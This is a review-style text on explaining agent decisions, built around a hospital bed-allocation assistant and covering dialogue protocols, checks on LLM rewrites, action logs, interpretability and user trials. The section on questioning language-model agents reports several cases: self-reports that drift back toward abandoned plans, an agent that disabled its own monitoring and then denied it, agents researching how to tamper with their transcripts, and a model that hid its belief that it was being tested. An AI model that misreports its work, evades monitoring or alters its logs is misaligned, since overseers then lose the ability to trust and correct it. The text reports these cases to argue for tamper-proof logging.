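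A protocol can also ensure that a dialogue ends. Castagna and colleagues forbid the explainee to repeat an objection that the explainer has already countered. Stepin and colleagues let users ask for each definition or range only once per explanation. Engelmann and colleagues don't prove that their dialogues always end, but a chain of "why?" questions about a bed should end, because every proof rests on facts that someone entered. At that point the assistant can say who entered the fact and when, much as MYCIN told physicians "You said so".

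A dialogue can end without the user understanding anything. The record doesn't distinguish an operator who concedes because a patient is waiting from one who is convinced. Strict limits on repeating questions could make this worse. A nurse who forgets a definition has a good reason to ask for it again, and the program would do better to repeat it than to refuse.

Free conversation suits the way people talk, as the overlapping moves in Madumal and colleagues' study show. An operator might write, "Why is 202b an adolescent bed? Anyway, patient5 is leaving today." Castagna and colleagues' protocol would not permit this message, because it contains a challenge followed by an assertion and the protocol allows only one such move per turn.

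They also doubt that language models can argue well, but they cite a study of GPT-3, which produced mostly fallacious arguments, and current models are far more capable. The better reason to keep a protocol is that it gives the agent a definite record of what it has claimed and what it still has to answer.

Developers can combine the two approaches by having a language model translate whatever the operator writes into moves. The assistant would record both parts of the message about 202b, answer the challenge, and then check whether patient5 is leaving. The operator could write freely, while the rules would limit what the assistant may do with a challenge. Experiments are needed to test whether people understand more after such a conversation than after reading a fixed text.

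The translation can still go wrong on very short messages. At the end of Engelmann's dialogue, the operator replies "Ok!" when told that bed 201a is booked, and the system records this as acceptance. After a long explanation, the same word might only mean "I've read it". If the assistant recorded that as acceptance, its commitment store would show that the operator had agreed to something they still doubted. The assistant should ask a question such as "Do you agree that 202b is unsuitable?" before it records agreement on a disputed point.

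## Wording answers with language models and checking that they are true

A language model can also write the assistant's side of the conversation. The templates for bed 101b produce accurate but clumsy sentences, and ACXON's comparisons of robot plans can take minutes to listen to. A language model can make this text shorter and smoother, but it may also change the facts.

### Rewriting narratives about robot plans

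*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a robot that helps a person inspect a tray of 12 metal cases for computer drives. The robot leaves any case it is unsure about for the person to check. The researchers recorded 18 runs with one person, varying how confident the robot had to be and the order in which the person worked. For each run, they counted the inspections, timed the task, and used the number of times the robot was unsure as the cost.

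A program then labelled each value as typical or atypical. For cost, it sorted the 18 values, found the narrowest range that contained at least 68% of them (13 values), and labelled everything inside that range typical. A run was typical only if its cost, time and number of inspections were all typical. An unusually good run could also be atypical. The researchers varied the runs on purpose, so "typical" describes their collection and not how the robot would usually work.

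Comparing each of the 18 runs with every other gives 153 pairs. ACXON generated narratives for each pair at three levels of detail, and gpt-oss:20b, a small OpenAI model that runs on one graphics card, rewrote them. The prompt was to shorten the text and simplify its language without changing the meaning.

One narrative starts "'Plan X' is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". The rewrite starts "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y" and then gives the times, costs and numbers of tasks. These are the averages for all 153 pairs:

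| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Reading ease before | Reading ease after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 18.7 | 87 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 741.7 | 104.7 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,788.6 | 131.8 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

The reading-ease score is higher for texts with shorter words and sentences. At level 3, the average narrative would take about 12 minutes to listen to, while the rewrite takes less than one. At level 1, the rewrite is nine words shorter but no easier to read, so the original would be good enough.

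The level 3 narratives are about 1,050 words longer than the level 2 narratives, but their rewrites are only 27 words longer than the level 2 rewrites, so the model probably dropped most of the extra detail. ACXON selects facts by explicit rules, whereas the prompt gave the model no guidance on which facts mattered.

The researchers also tested the request "Make the explanation shorter", which cut the average length at level 3 from 120.7 words to 61 in a second set of rewrites. In the published example, the shorter version keeps the statement that Plan X is typical but omits the one that Plan Y is atypical.

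One level 3 rewrite failed badly. It cut a narrative from 4,876 words to 941, mostly bullet points, and lowered the reading-ease score from −18 to −147. A simple length limit would have caught this. Each explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds to produce, which is slow for a conversation, though faster hardware or a smaller model would help.

### Why shared words don't show that an answer is true

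To test whether the rewrites kept their meaning, the researchers calculated the similarity scores in the table. A program counts the words in each text, leaving out common ones such as "the", and compares the two lists of counts, **a** and **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The score is 1 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. The researchers concluded from the high scores that the rewrites were faithful to the narratives. But the counts ignore word order, as these two versions show:

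```
Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y. Plan X costs 0, and Plan Y costs 3.
Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X. Plan Y costs 0, and Plan X costs 3.
```

Without the common words, both versions contain "plan" four times, "X", "Y" and "costs" twice each, and "cheaper", "0" and "3" once each. They would therefore get the same score against any narrative, even though the second reverses which plan is cheaper.

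The score may miss other errors. The researchers used a word counter from scikit-learn, a Python library. By default it skips one-character words, so it wouldn't count "X", "Y", "0" or "3". The library's list of common English words to ignore includes "not". If the researchers used that list, "Plan X is not cheaper" would score the same as "Plan X is cheaper". A correct rewrite also loses points for replacing "makespan" with "time".

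The rewrites may still be accurate, since the researchers read them and reported problems only with length and format. But the scores would be just as good if some of the comparisons were backwards.

### Checking each statement against the knowledge base

A better check would compare statements instead of words. ACXON builds its narratives from facts in the robot's knowledge base, such as `cheaper(PlanX, PlanY)` and `cost(PlanX, 0)`, so developers already have something to compare the rewrite with. The check could work like this:

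1. A second program converts every statement in the rewrite into the same form as the stored facts.
2. It looks up each statement in the knowledge base. The statement passes if it is there or follows from the rules, as "Plan Y is dearer than Plan X" does.
3. It rejects the rewrite if any statement contradicts the knowledge base or has no support in it.
4. It checks that the rewrite still contains the facts developers have marked as essential, such as both costs whenever the answer compares them.
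5. If the rewrite fails, the model tries again. After a second failure, the user gets the original text.

In the swapped version, the first sentence becomes `cheaper(PlanY, PlanX)`, which contradicts the knowledge base, so the check rejects it.

The bed assistant also needs this protection. The false statement "Patient2 needs semi-intensive care and patient1 needs minimal care" uses the same words as the true one, and a nurse who believed it might give both patients the wrong care. The assistant's reasoner could do the lookup, and the assistant should leave out any statement that the reasoner can prove neither true nor false.

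The first step is the weakest because it probably needs another language model, which could misread a sentence. Developers can measure how often this happens by adding errors to correct rewrites. They could swap the plans, change a number or insert "not" in each of the study's 459 rewrites, then count how many errors the check catches and how many correct rewrites it rejects.

The check also doesn't test whether the stored facts are right, so a faithful rewrite would repeat any errors in them. In the published example, Plan Y has a cost of 3 and 18 tasks. If the robot was unsure about three of the 12 cases and the person inspected those again, there should be 15 tasks. The person may have rechecked three other cases, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

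### Answering from documents

The hospital's policies or training manuals may give the reasons that the ontology's rules lack, and a program could find the relevant passage when someone asks.

AskJill, a question-answering program built at the Georgia Institute of Technology, draws on a user guide to answer questions about VERA, a website where people build and simulate ecosystems. Goel, Nandan and colleagues chose the guide as a source because most software already has one and few people read it closely (*Explanation as Question Answering based on User Guides*).

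A classifier first assigns the question to one of seven categories. AskJill then uses a query template for that category to search a database based on the 27-page guide. It answers only if its confidence is above 97%. Otherwise, it suggests topics it can handle or links to the guide.

AskJill correctly answered all 3,053 of its training questions, most of which came from templates, but only 19 of the 31 questions that people typed while using VERA. The 31 questions came from only eight people, including members of the research team's own laboratory. Most of the questions it missed were about simulation details outside its scope. In response to the users' questions, the developers added missing material to the guide and retrained the program.

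But a user guide describes only how a system works in general. Suppose a student simulates an insect attacking kudzu, an invasive plant, and the simulation shows a native tree surviving. AskJill can define the simulation's settings, but it can't explain this result. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the guide can't explain an agent's individual decisions and suggest adding a trace of them. Similarly, a bed assistant with only the hospital's manual could state the policy on sharing rooms but not explain why patient8 got bed 201a.

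The program in Sovrano and Vitali's *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2022) combines documents with information about individual cases. It turns web pages and other texts into a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements. It then adds this material to the output of tools that explain two predictors, one for credit approval and one for heart disease.

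They also want the program to anticipate questions. Following the philosopher Peter Achinstein, they distinguish explaining from answering by the intention to make someone understand. In software, they represent this intention by having the program answer standard questions, such as what something is for or how it works, before the user asks them. The program groups information under these questions to give the user an overview, and the user can then ask their own. This would help a newcomer to the ward who doesn't know what to ask.

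### When a plausible reason replaces the real one

Mixing documents with case data creates a new risk, because a reason from a document can sound like the system's own. *Enhancing Model Transparency* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that predicts whether a bank will accept a loan application or whether a passenger on the Titanic survived. It explains a prediction with Shapley values, which divide the credit for the prediction among the inputs.

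Shapley values can show that gender mattered most to a prediction of whether a Titanic passenger survived, but not why. The researchers therefore added arguments about the domain. Each link between an input and a prediction has a tree of arguments, with a main claim at the root and arguments for and against it below. For gender, the main claim is that women were more likely to survive, and one supporting argument is that they had priority for the lifeboats. The researchers took the Titanic arguments from historical studies. ChatGPT wrote the arguments about credit, and people checked them.

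In a published dialogue, the chatbot predicts that the bank would accept the user's application and shows that the loan's size had the most influence. The user asks why a large loan improves their chances. The chatbot answers that larger loans can be riskier for lenders, who then examine the borrower's finances more strictly.

The answer makes sense as a remark about banking, but it explains why a large loan would *reduce* the user's chances. It also has nothing to do with how the program made its prediction. The program is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that learned patterns from past loans, and nobody gave it a concept of a lender's risk. The true answer might be an odd pattern in the data.

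In their experiment, Feustel and colleagues gave some participants a predictor trained on reversed outcomes, so that it learned to predict death for passengers who had survived. The chatbot's historical arguments were separate from the predictor and stayed the same. It could still say that women had priority for the lifeboats, which is true of the Titanic but doesn't explain a predictor that has learned the opposite. The researchers hoped that users would notice the conflict and realise that the predictor was faulty.

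Separating the two kinds of reason would make such conflicts easier to spot. The loan chatbot could have answered, "In this model, a larger loan raised your score. I don't know why. Lenders usually treat larger loans as riskier, so this may be a fault." Likewise, the bed assistant should cite a hospital policy that favours 201a only as a justification, unless the policy also affected the optimiser's choice. Developers can test this by running the optimiser with and without the policy.

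### Asking a language-model agent what it did

Many newer agents are language models. They receive a task in ordinary words, then write out reasoning and call tools, such as a database or an optimiser, until they finish. A hospital could include its policies in the model's instructions, but unlike a reasoner, the model keeps no record of which rule led to which action. The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for a self-report, its own account of what it did or why.

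A language model can report a fact correctly and still act in a way that contradicts it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an agent moves between cells and sometimes chooses a direction blocked by a wall. The researchers showed the model the same scene again with varying amounts of its original reasoning, but without its final move, and asked about the walls. In all three cases where the agent had walked into a wall, the model correctly reported that the chosen direction was blocked.

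Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a correct report may not reflect what guided the action. A BDI agent that believed a route was blocked would not normally select a plan that required the route to be clear, but developers can't assume that a belief reported by a language model affected what it did.

Self-reports also leave a lot out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' plans and final reports with records of their actions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, whether or not the session had gone well. Leaving out routine actions is reasonable in a summary. More worryingly, the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report shifted back towards the plan.

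On a ward, an agent might plan to check ten beds, lose its connection to the database after four, and pick one of those four. If it then reported "I checked the available beds and chose 201a", it would sound as if the plan had worked. An operator would most need an accurate report when the plan had failed like this.

A report can also be plainly false. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a program's monitoring and then told the user that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

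Developers can test a stated reason by changing it and rerunning the task. If an agent gives the nurse's exception as its reason for choosing 201a, they can remove the exception from its instructions and run the same task several times, since a language model can act differently each time. If the agent still chooses 201a about as often, the exception probably made little difference. This test takes too long for most conversations, but it would be practical for investigating a complaint.

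### Answering from the action log

Software can record each tool an agent calls, with its inputs and results, without relying on the agent's account. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) surveys many programs for using these logs. For example, Langfuse and MLflow record what an agent does, and CodeTracer helps find the step where a run failed. AGDebugger lets developers edit the history of a group of agents and replay it, which would help with the test of the nurse's exception.

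A log in time order can be misleading. This is an invented example for the bed assistant:

```
09:02  read_ward()                          -> ward_data
09:03  check_bed("103a", "patient8")        -> unsuitable
09:04  read_exception("patient8")           -> exception
09:05  run_optimiser(ward_data, exception)  -> 201a
```

A reader might wrongly conclude from this that the agent chose 201a because 103a was unsuitable. The optimiser received only the ward data and the exception, so the check on 103a had no effect on its result.

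Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, present a prototype that shows these connections. It converts a log into a provenance graph, a diagram of which action produced which data and which later actions used them. In this example, arrows would lead to 201a from the ward data and the exception, but not from the check on 103a. AgentTrails can also line up graphs from several runs to show where they differ. A developer could use this to find out why the assistant picked 201a on Monday and another bed on Tuesday.

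The graph is most informative when tools exchange data directly. If the language model had picked the bed, everything it had read would count as an input, including the result for 103a, and the graph would not show which of those inputs it had used.

Most users won't want to read a graph, so developers can have a language model answer questions from the logs. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system that tests claims about an agent's behaviour across many runs, such as "The agent often skips the check for exceptions." Its Investigator component must mark each claim as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. For each piece of evidence, it gives the identifier of the run, an exact quotation from the log and a short explanation. Its instructions forbid it to generalise from a comparison of fewer than 20 runs or to call its confidence high unless it has more than 100.

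The quotations make the answers easier to check than a self-report, since a text search can confirm that each quotation is in the log. A person still has to judge whether they support the claim. A system answering a nurse's question about one bed could also show the relevant log entry under the answer.

Developers must also store the log where the agent can't change it. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) describes agents researching how to tamper with their own transcripts.

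### Reading the model's internal activity

Logs and self-reports don't show what happened inside the model between reading its instructions and choosing an action. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this record may be getting less complete. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

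One method translates these numbers into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first copy turns an activation into a description, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers.

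When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A self-report or an action log could easily have left this out. The researchers needed to support their findings with other methods, and did, because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A description could include a false detail that the second copy ignores, and the reconstruction would be just as good.

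Even an accurate description of an activation may not explain an action, because the activation can contain a fact that has no influence on what the model does next. The study of agents walking into walls used a simpler method, training small programs called probes to read the positions of walls from activations. On 15 decisions, the model's reports about the walls were all correct, while the probes made mistakes. The paper warns against concluding that reports are more faithful in general, because a model that processes the scene again can answer correctly whether or not it used the information when it chose its action.

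The table compares the sources an agent's developers could use for an answer:

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Proof trace | Which facts and rules led to a conclusion | Whether the facts and rules are right, or why another program made a choice |
| Action log | What the agent did, when, and what its tools returned | Why a language model chose an action |
| Self-report | What the agent states about its actions and reasons, in words the user can question | Whether the account is complete, true, or related to what produced the action |
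| Text decoded from activations | Information inside the model that it may not have mentioned | Whether the description is accurate, or whether the information affected the action |

Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are also of little use to a nurse with a question about a bed. For now, they suit developers who suspect that an agent's account is wrong and can check the tools' output against the agent's log and its behaviour in repeated runs.

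A language-model assistant could let the reasoner determine suitability and use the proof to answer the nurse's question "Why is 101b unsuitable?" It could answer "Did you check 103a?" from the log. If the nurse asks why it consulted the optimiser, the only source may be the model's own account. The assistant can still answer, but it should tell the nurse that it has no record of the reason.

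## Testing the answers and trying them on the people an agent serves

A true, well-worded answer can still fail a nurse. It may answer a question the nurse didn't ask, or the nurse may misunderstand it, or understand it and choose the wrong bed anyway. Testing an explainable agent therefore means finding out five things, each by a different method:

| What to find out | How to test it for the bed assistant |
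|---|---|
| Did the program interpret the question correctly? | Staff type questions in their own words, and someone compares what they meant with the user intent, patient and bed the program picked |
| Is the answer true? | Check each statement against the ward's records and the hospital's policy |
| Does it give the real reason? | Remove the stated reason, run the program again, and see whether the outcome changes |
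| Does the explainee understand more? | Ask them to predict what the assistant will do with a new patient |
| Does the explainee decide better? | Compare people's decisions with and without explanations, both when the assistant is right and when it is wrong |

Developers can do the second and third tests without participants. The third can mislead when an outcome has two causes. Bed 202b was unsuitable for patient8 because of both age group and level of care, so removing the age rule alone would not change the outcome, even though age was a real reason. The tester would have to remove the level-of-care mismatch first.

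For the fourth test, the new case must differ from the one the assistant explained. After the explanation for bed 101b, a tester could describe another room, where one patient needs intensive care, and ask whether a minimal-care patient may have the second bed. The user can work this out by knowing that one patient sets the level of care for the whole room, but not by remembering that 101b is unsuitable.

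The fifth test has to include bad suggestions, because if every suggestion were good, an explanation that persuaded people to accept them all would get a perfect score.

### Why satisfaction ratings don't answer these questions

Researchers often skip these tests and ask people whether they liked or understood the explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared such ratings with people's ability to predict an AI's decisions. Participants predicted substantially worse when the explanations were only 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. Even so, 40% and 37% of them agreed or strongly agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those given fully correct explanations.

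Ratings on the five questions correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with the accuracy of the predictions (0.24 at most). None of the ratings accounted for more than about 6% of the variation in accuracy (0.24 squared).

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), an agent explained a Social Security problem to people new to the subject. Users were satisfied even with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. Tests of what people had learned identified the helpful explanations better than user satisfaction did.

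Ratings are even less useful for the first three questions. An operator may be happy with a sensible answer to a question the system misread, and can't see from the screen whether a stated reason is true or affected the outcome. Developers can still learn from ratings that an answer is annoying or too long, which matters if people are going to read it.

### The first hospital trial

Engelmann tried the bed assistant twice with staff from Hospital São Lucas in Porto Alegre, Brazil. The first trial tested whether the assistant's functions suited the hospital. It used invented data on 40 beds, 35 inpatients and six bed requests, and an ontology with five rules instead of the full version's 40.

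There were two participants. One had managed beds for nine years. The other had been the hospital's medical coordinator for a year and had helped write a manual, with rules for allocating beds, that many Brazilian hospitals use. They watched a video about the system, tried it online in their own time, and answered eight questions on a five-point scale. Four of the questions were about the rules or the explanations:

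| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the program's rules match the hospital's? | Some rules were missing or needed changing |
| Are the chatbot's answers easy to understand? | One specialist strongly disagreed |
| Can it check an allocation and explain which rules it breaks? | Both agreed |
| Can it explain clearly why a bed is or isn't suitable? | One agreed and one disagreed |

The specialists wanted rules about infections, health insurance and the information sent by the unit requesting a bed. Without these rules, the assistant's reasons sometimes differed from the hospital's. Engelmann says this caused the strong disagreement about whether the answers were easy to understand. The complaint was therefore about the content of the answers, but a developer who saw only the rating might have reworded them without adding the missing rules.

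The conference paper on MAIDS contradicts the thesis on two results of this trial. In the paper, Engelmann and colleagues report that both specialists found the answers and the explanations of suitability easy to understand. The thesis is probably safer to rely on, because it is more specific and gives a reason for the negative rating. With only two participants, one changed answer lowers agreement from 100% to 50%.

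Another problem is that neither specialist asked whether a bed was suitable, or why, in the logs, which Engelmann describes as containing all the requests. The first specialist asked for one suggestion and declined it. The second asked for several suggestions and had the assistant check a plan four times. Two of those checks produced only a message that no plan had arrived. The other two both produced the objection that bed 301b had the wrong speciality and type of referral for one patient. After the second objection, the specialist went ahead with the allocation.

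The specialists may therefore have based their ratings of the suitability explanations on the video. The first specialist never asked the assistant to check a plan either, but agreed that it could check one and explain the result.

The second specialist missed at least one good opportunity to ask why. The assistant twice suggested bed 103a for a patient called Maria da Silva, then produced an optimised allocation that gave 103a to somebody else and put her in 205a. The specialist accepted it without asking about the change, although the researchers had invited both participants to ask for explanations.

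Despite these problems, the hospital's managers asked the researchers to help them use the assistant every day once it could connect to the hospital's systems. This shows they saw a use for it, but they may have wanted its suggestions more than its explanations.

### The second hospital trial

The second trial used real hospital data covering 80 beds, 45 inpatients, 42 bed requests and 65 infections. The ontology had 12 rules. Again there were two specialists, chosen for their experience in bed allocation, one with six years and the other with 22.

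One specialist was at the hospital and the other joined by video call. The researchers showed them examples of questions they could ask. The specialists then decided together what to ask, and the researchers typed it in.

The questionnaire was based on a list by Philip Cohen, a dialogue researcher, of what a system that helps people with tasks should be able to do. According to Engelmann, the specialists agreed or strongly agreed that the assistant met Cohen's requirements. The table sets the eight questions beside the relevant part of the logged session:

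| Question | What happened in the session |
|---|---|
| Do the rules match the hospital's? | The assistant rejected one bed, citing the patient's coverage |
| Are the answers easy to understand? | Most answers were one sentence long |
| Can it handle two superlatives in one question? | It named the smallest room with the fewest patients and the biggest with the most |
| Does it understand what users want when they don't spell it out? | Asked to allocate a bed, it offered to check suitability first |
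| Can it explain clearly whether a bed is suitable? | It answered two "why" questions |
| Can it talk to several users and consider all their requests? | It used the nurse's exception when it answered the operator |
| Does it reason about what the user is trying to do? | After finding a free bed, it asked whether to put a patient there |
| Does it know when someone else has the authority? | It told the operator to ask a manager for an exception |

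The session is a reasonable demonstration that these functions work, but a weak test of them. The question about the smallest room with the fewest patients was the questionnaire's own example of a double superlative. Dialogflow had a separate user intent for it, and another for the biggest room with the most patients. The assistant could therefore answer both questions without being able to interpret superlatives in general.

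The session also can't show how well the program would understand staff, because researchers who knew the system typed the questions. The log records the user intents that Dialogflow picked but not the wording of the questions, so nobody can check from it whether Dialogflow interpreted them correctly.

The specialists suggested letting users speak to the assistant and having it list the free beds when asked for one, instead of naming only bed 3132 as it had done.

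The researchers could have run a much stronger test with the real data by having the assistant suggest beds for the 42 waiting requests and comparing its suggestions with the beds that staff chose. But nobody in the logged session asked the optimiser for a suggestion.

### What two people can show

Two people can show that a problem exists. If an experienced bed manager points out that the hospital considers infections and the program doesn't, the developers don't need a larger trial to confirm it. This alone made the first trial worth running. The second ontology included more of what the hospital considers, such as coverage.

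Two people are too few to show how common an opinion is. If only half of a hospital's staff found the answers clear, two people picked at random would both find them clear a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Even if only 22% of the staff did, both would find them clear about 5% of the time. These specialists were also not chosen at random, and those in the second trial saw the answers together, so they may have influenced each other's opinions.

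A small trial will also miss most of the less common problems. If one user in ten would misread a certain sentence, a trial with two users has a 19% chance of including one of them. The chance reaches 95% with 29 users.

### Contrastive answers and full answers from a BDI agent

Larger studies have tested some methods for explaining agents, though with members of the public and in simpler situations. Winikoff recruited people online to compare a BDI agent's full answers with its shorter contrastive ones. Of the 161 people who responded, Winikoff excluded 30 who failed at least one attention check and another 27 whose answers to different questions about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. The second exclusion is a little risky because trust was also one of the results the study was meant to measure.

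Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. There were three groups of about 35 people: one got full explanations, one got contrastive explanations and one got none. At the end, everyone saw both explanations for each scenario and chose between them.

Participants preferred the contrastive answer when the robot fetched ingredients and when it mixed the batter by hand. They preferred the full answer in the spatula and low-battery scenarios. In the last two scenarios they had no significant preference, and in one of these they split into two camps. The groups rated the two kinds of explanation similarly for quality and level of detail.

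Trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, the median was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. Participants given contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had done the right thing in the first two scenarios.

The evidence that contrastive explanations improve understanding is weak. Participants rated their own understanding, and their ratings were significantly higher with contrastive explanations in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.041). Even if the explanations made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

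More surprisingly, neither kind of explanation raised trust significantly compared with no explanation. In the spatula scenario and the one where the drone flew towards its charger, people who had read the full explanation were *less* confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none. Contrastive explanations made no significant difference either way.

Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust. The scenarios may be another reason. Participants in every group had read that the robot had no mixer, or that the drone's battery was low, before they learned what the system did, and the explanation then repeated these facts. An operator asking about bed 101b may not know that patient1 needs semi-intensive care, so an explanation may tell them more.

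In two of the three drone scenarios, the full explanations also got the drone's task wrong. This may explain some of the difference in trust between the two drone groups. Quality ratings may also not reveal such mistakes, since participants didn't rate the faulty explanations significantly lower than the contrastive ones, which didn't contain the mistake.

More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Winikoff describes the systems in the study as trustworthy, so we can't tell from the results whether either kind of explanation would help people notice a bad decision. Trust in each system also correlated with people's general trust in technology (0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone).

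### A test of prediction and a test of opinion

In an earlier experiment, Madumal and colleagues tested what people had understood. They recruited 120 people online to watch an agent play StarCraft II, in four groups of 30. Two groups got answers from the causal graph described earlier, one of them in a more detailed version. A third group was told only which features of the game an action was likely to increase, and the fourth got no explanations.

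Participants first watched five short clips. In the groups with explanations, they could pick "why" or "why not" questions from a menu after each clip. Then they watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
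| Detailed causal graph | 10.20 |
| Relevant features | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The standard causal explanations did significantly better than relevant features (p = 0.034) and no explanation (p = 0.006), but the detailed version did not. The standard version beat no explanation by 2.4 points, a little more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the people without explanations had learned very little from the clips alone.

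Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficient in detail than the relevant features. Their predictions were better too, but their ratings of their own understanding were not significantly higher, so a researcher relying on those ratings would have missed the improvement. The causal explanations had no significant effect on trust, and Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

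Kasenberg and colleagues tested their shopping robot by asking for opinions. They had 89 people read five conversations in which the robot justified its decisions. Each person saw one of three versions:

- the system's own answers, in ordinary English
- short handwritten answers with no details, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules"
- answers with the same content as the system's own, but with the rules in a stiff, literal translation from logic.

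People rated whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, whether they understood how it made decisions, and whether they trusted it to follow norms in a principled way. The system's answers scored highest on all three. The version people saw accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings of understanding what the robot was communicating, 28% for understanding its decisions, and 12% for trust. Every comparison was significant except the one between the system's answers and the short ones on trust (p = 0.06).

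These differences are large, but the alternatives were weak. One left out information people needed, and the other contained phrases like "eventually leave the store and holding the watch". The study therefore supports giving details in readable English, but it doesn't show that people could apply the robot's rules to a new case. To test that, the researchers could have asked, for example, whether the robot would steal one item if that were the only way to bring home ten (it would not).

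### What an adequate trial would involve

A better trial of the bed assistant could start with past cases, so that no patient is at risk. Staff would work through them and type any questions they liked, and the log would keep their exact words. Two people would independently label what each question asked for. Developers could then measure how often the program interpreted the questions correctly, check its answers against the records, and remove the stated reasons one at a time to see which had affected the outcome. They should fix any faults they find before testing whether the answers help anyone.

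For the main trial, two groups of staff would get the same suggestions for the same patients. Only one group could ask for explanations, but both could look up the ward's records, as they would at work. The developers would make some suggestions wrong on purpose, for instance by deleting a record of an infection. Experienced staff who hadn't seen the suggestions would decide beforehand which beds were acceptable.

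The researchers would count how many bad suggestions each group rejected and how many good ones it accepted. They need both figures because a group that distrusted every suggestion would also reject all the bad ones. They should also time the groups' decisions and, at the end, ask both groups to predict the assistant's decisions about new patients without seeing any explanations.

The number of participants depends on how large an effect would matter. Suppose people reject 50% of bad suggestions without explanations, and the hospital would want to know if explanations raised this to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

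n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

judgements, if every judgement comes from a different person. Fewer people are enough if each one judges several bad suggestions, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. With ten bad suggestions per person and a correlation of 0.2 between that person's judgements, the total rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 252 judgements. That is 26 people in each group, or 52 altogether. The 50%, 70% and 0.2 are guesses that a pilot study could replace.

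Few hospitals have 52 people who allocate beds, so several would have to take part. This would also test the assistant on people who didn't help build it, though the developers would first have to adapt the rules to each hospital.

If the explanations helped, the hospitals could then try the assistant on live wards, with staff still making every decision. The researchers should count how often anyone there asks "why". Neither specialist asked it in the first trial at São Lucas, even though the researchers invited questions and no patients were waiting.

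## What experiments show about asking questions compared with reading a fixed explanation

Gilbert proposed that people and programs should build explanations through dialogue. Several experiments relevant to this proposal compare conversations with static explanations, which are fixed texts or pictures that the user can't question. In most of these experiments, people with little knowledge of AI receive explanations of a classifier's predictions.

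### Follow-up questions to a human expert

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested conversation under favourable conditions, with human experts giving the answers. Each of the 120 participants saw five images that three classifiers had labelled identically. For each image, they chose the classifier they expected to be most accurate on new images, using only pictures of the areas that had influenced each classifier. For example, a classifier influenced by a cat's head and body was a better choice than one also influenced by the background.

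Half of the participants saw pictures made by LIME, and half saw heat maps made by another program, Grad-CAM. Within each half, 30 people then discussed the explanation with what they thought was a chatbot, but an expert was typing the replies. The other 30 spent 15 minutes rereading the explanation. Everyone then repeated the test.

With LIME, the share of correct choices rose from 38% to 53% after a conversation and from 37% to 40% after rereading. With Grad-CAM, it rose from 82% to 92% after a conversation and fell from 81% to 79% after rereading. With both methods, the conversation group improved by 12 percentage points more than the rereading group. The final gaps between the groups were fairly large, at about 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations. Conversation also raised people's ratings of their own understanding and their trust in the explanation method.

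However, the conversation group also had access to an expert's knowledge, while the other group could only reread the same page. Many of the 397 questions were about the basics of machine learning or how the explanation method worked. A good written introduction to these topics might have helped just as much. The experiment therefore shows that people benefit when someone fills the gaps in their knowledge, but not that this requires a conversation.

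The researchers also picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations, so anyone who learned to read the explanations could rely on them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a conversation would help people notice a misleading explanation.

### Replacing the expert with a trained model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the experts with EMCEE, a model that can discuss images. They started with an existing model, LLaVa-1.5, and used it to generate 2,000 practice conversations. They then removed answers that a second program classified as false and trained the model on the rest. They repeated this five times.

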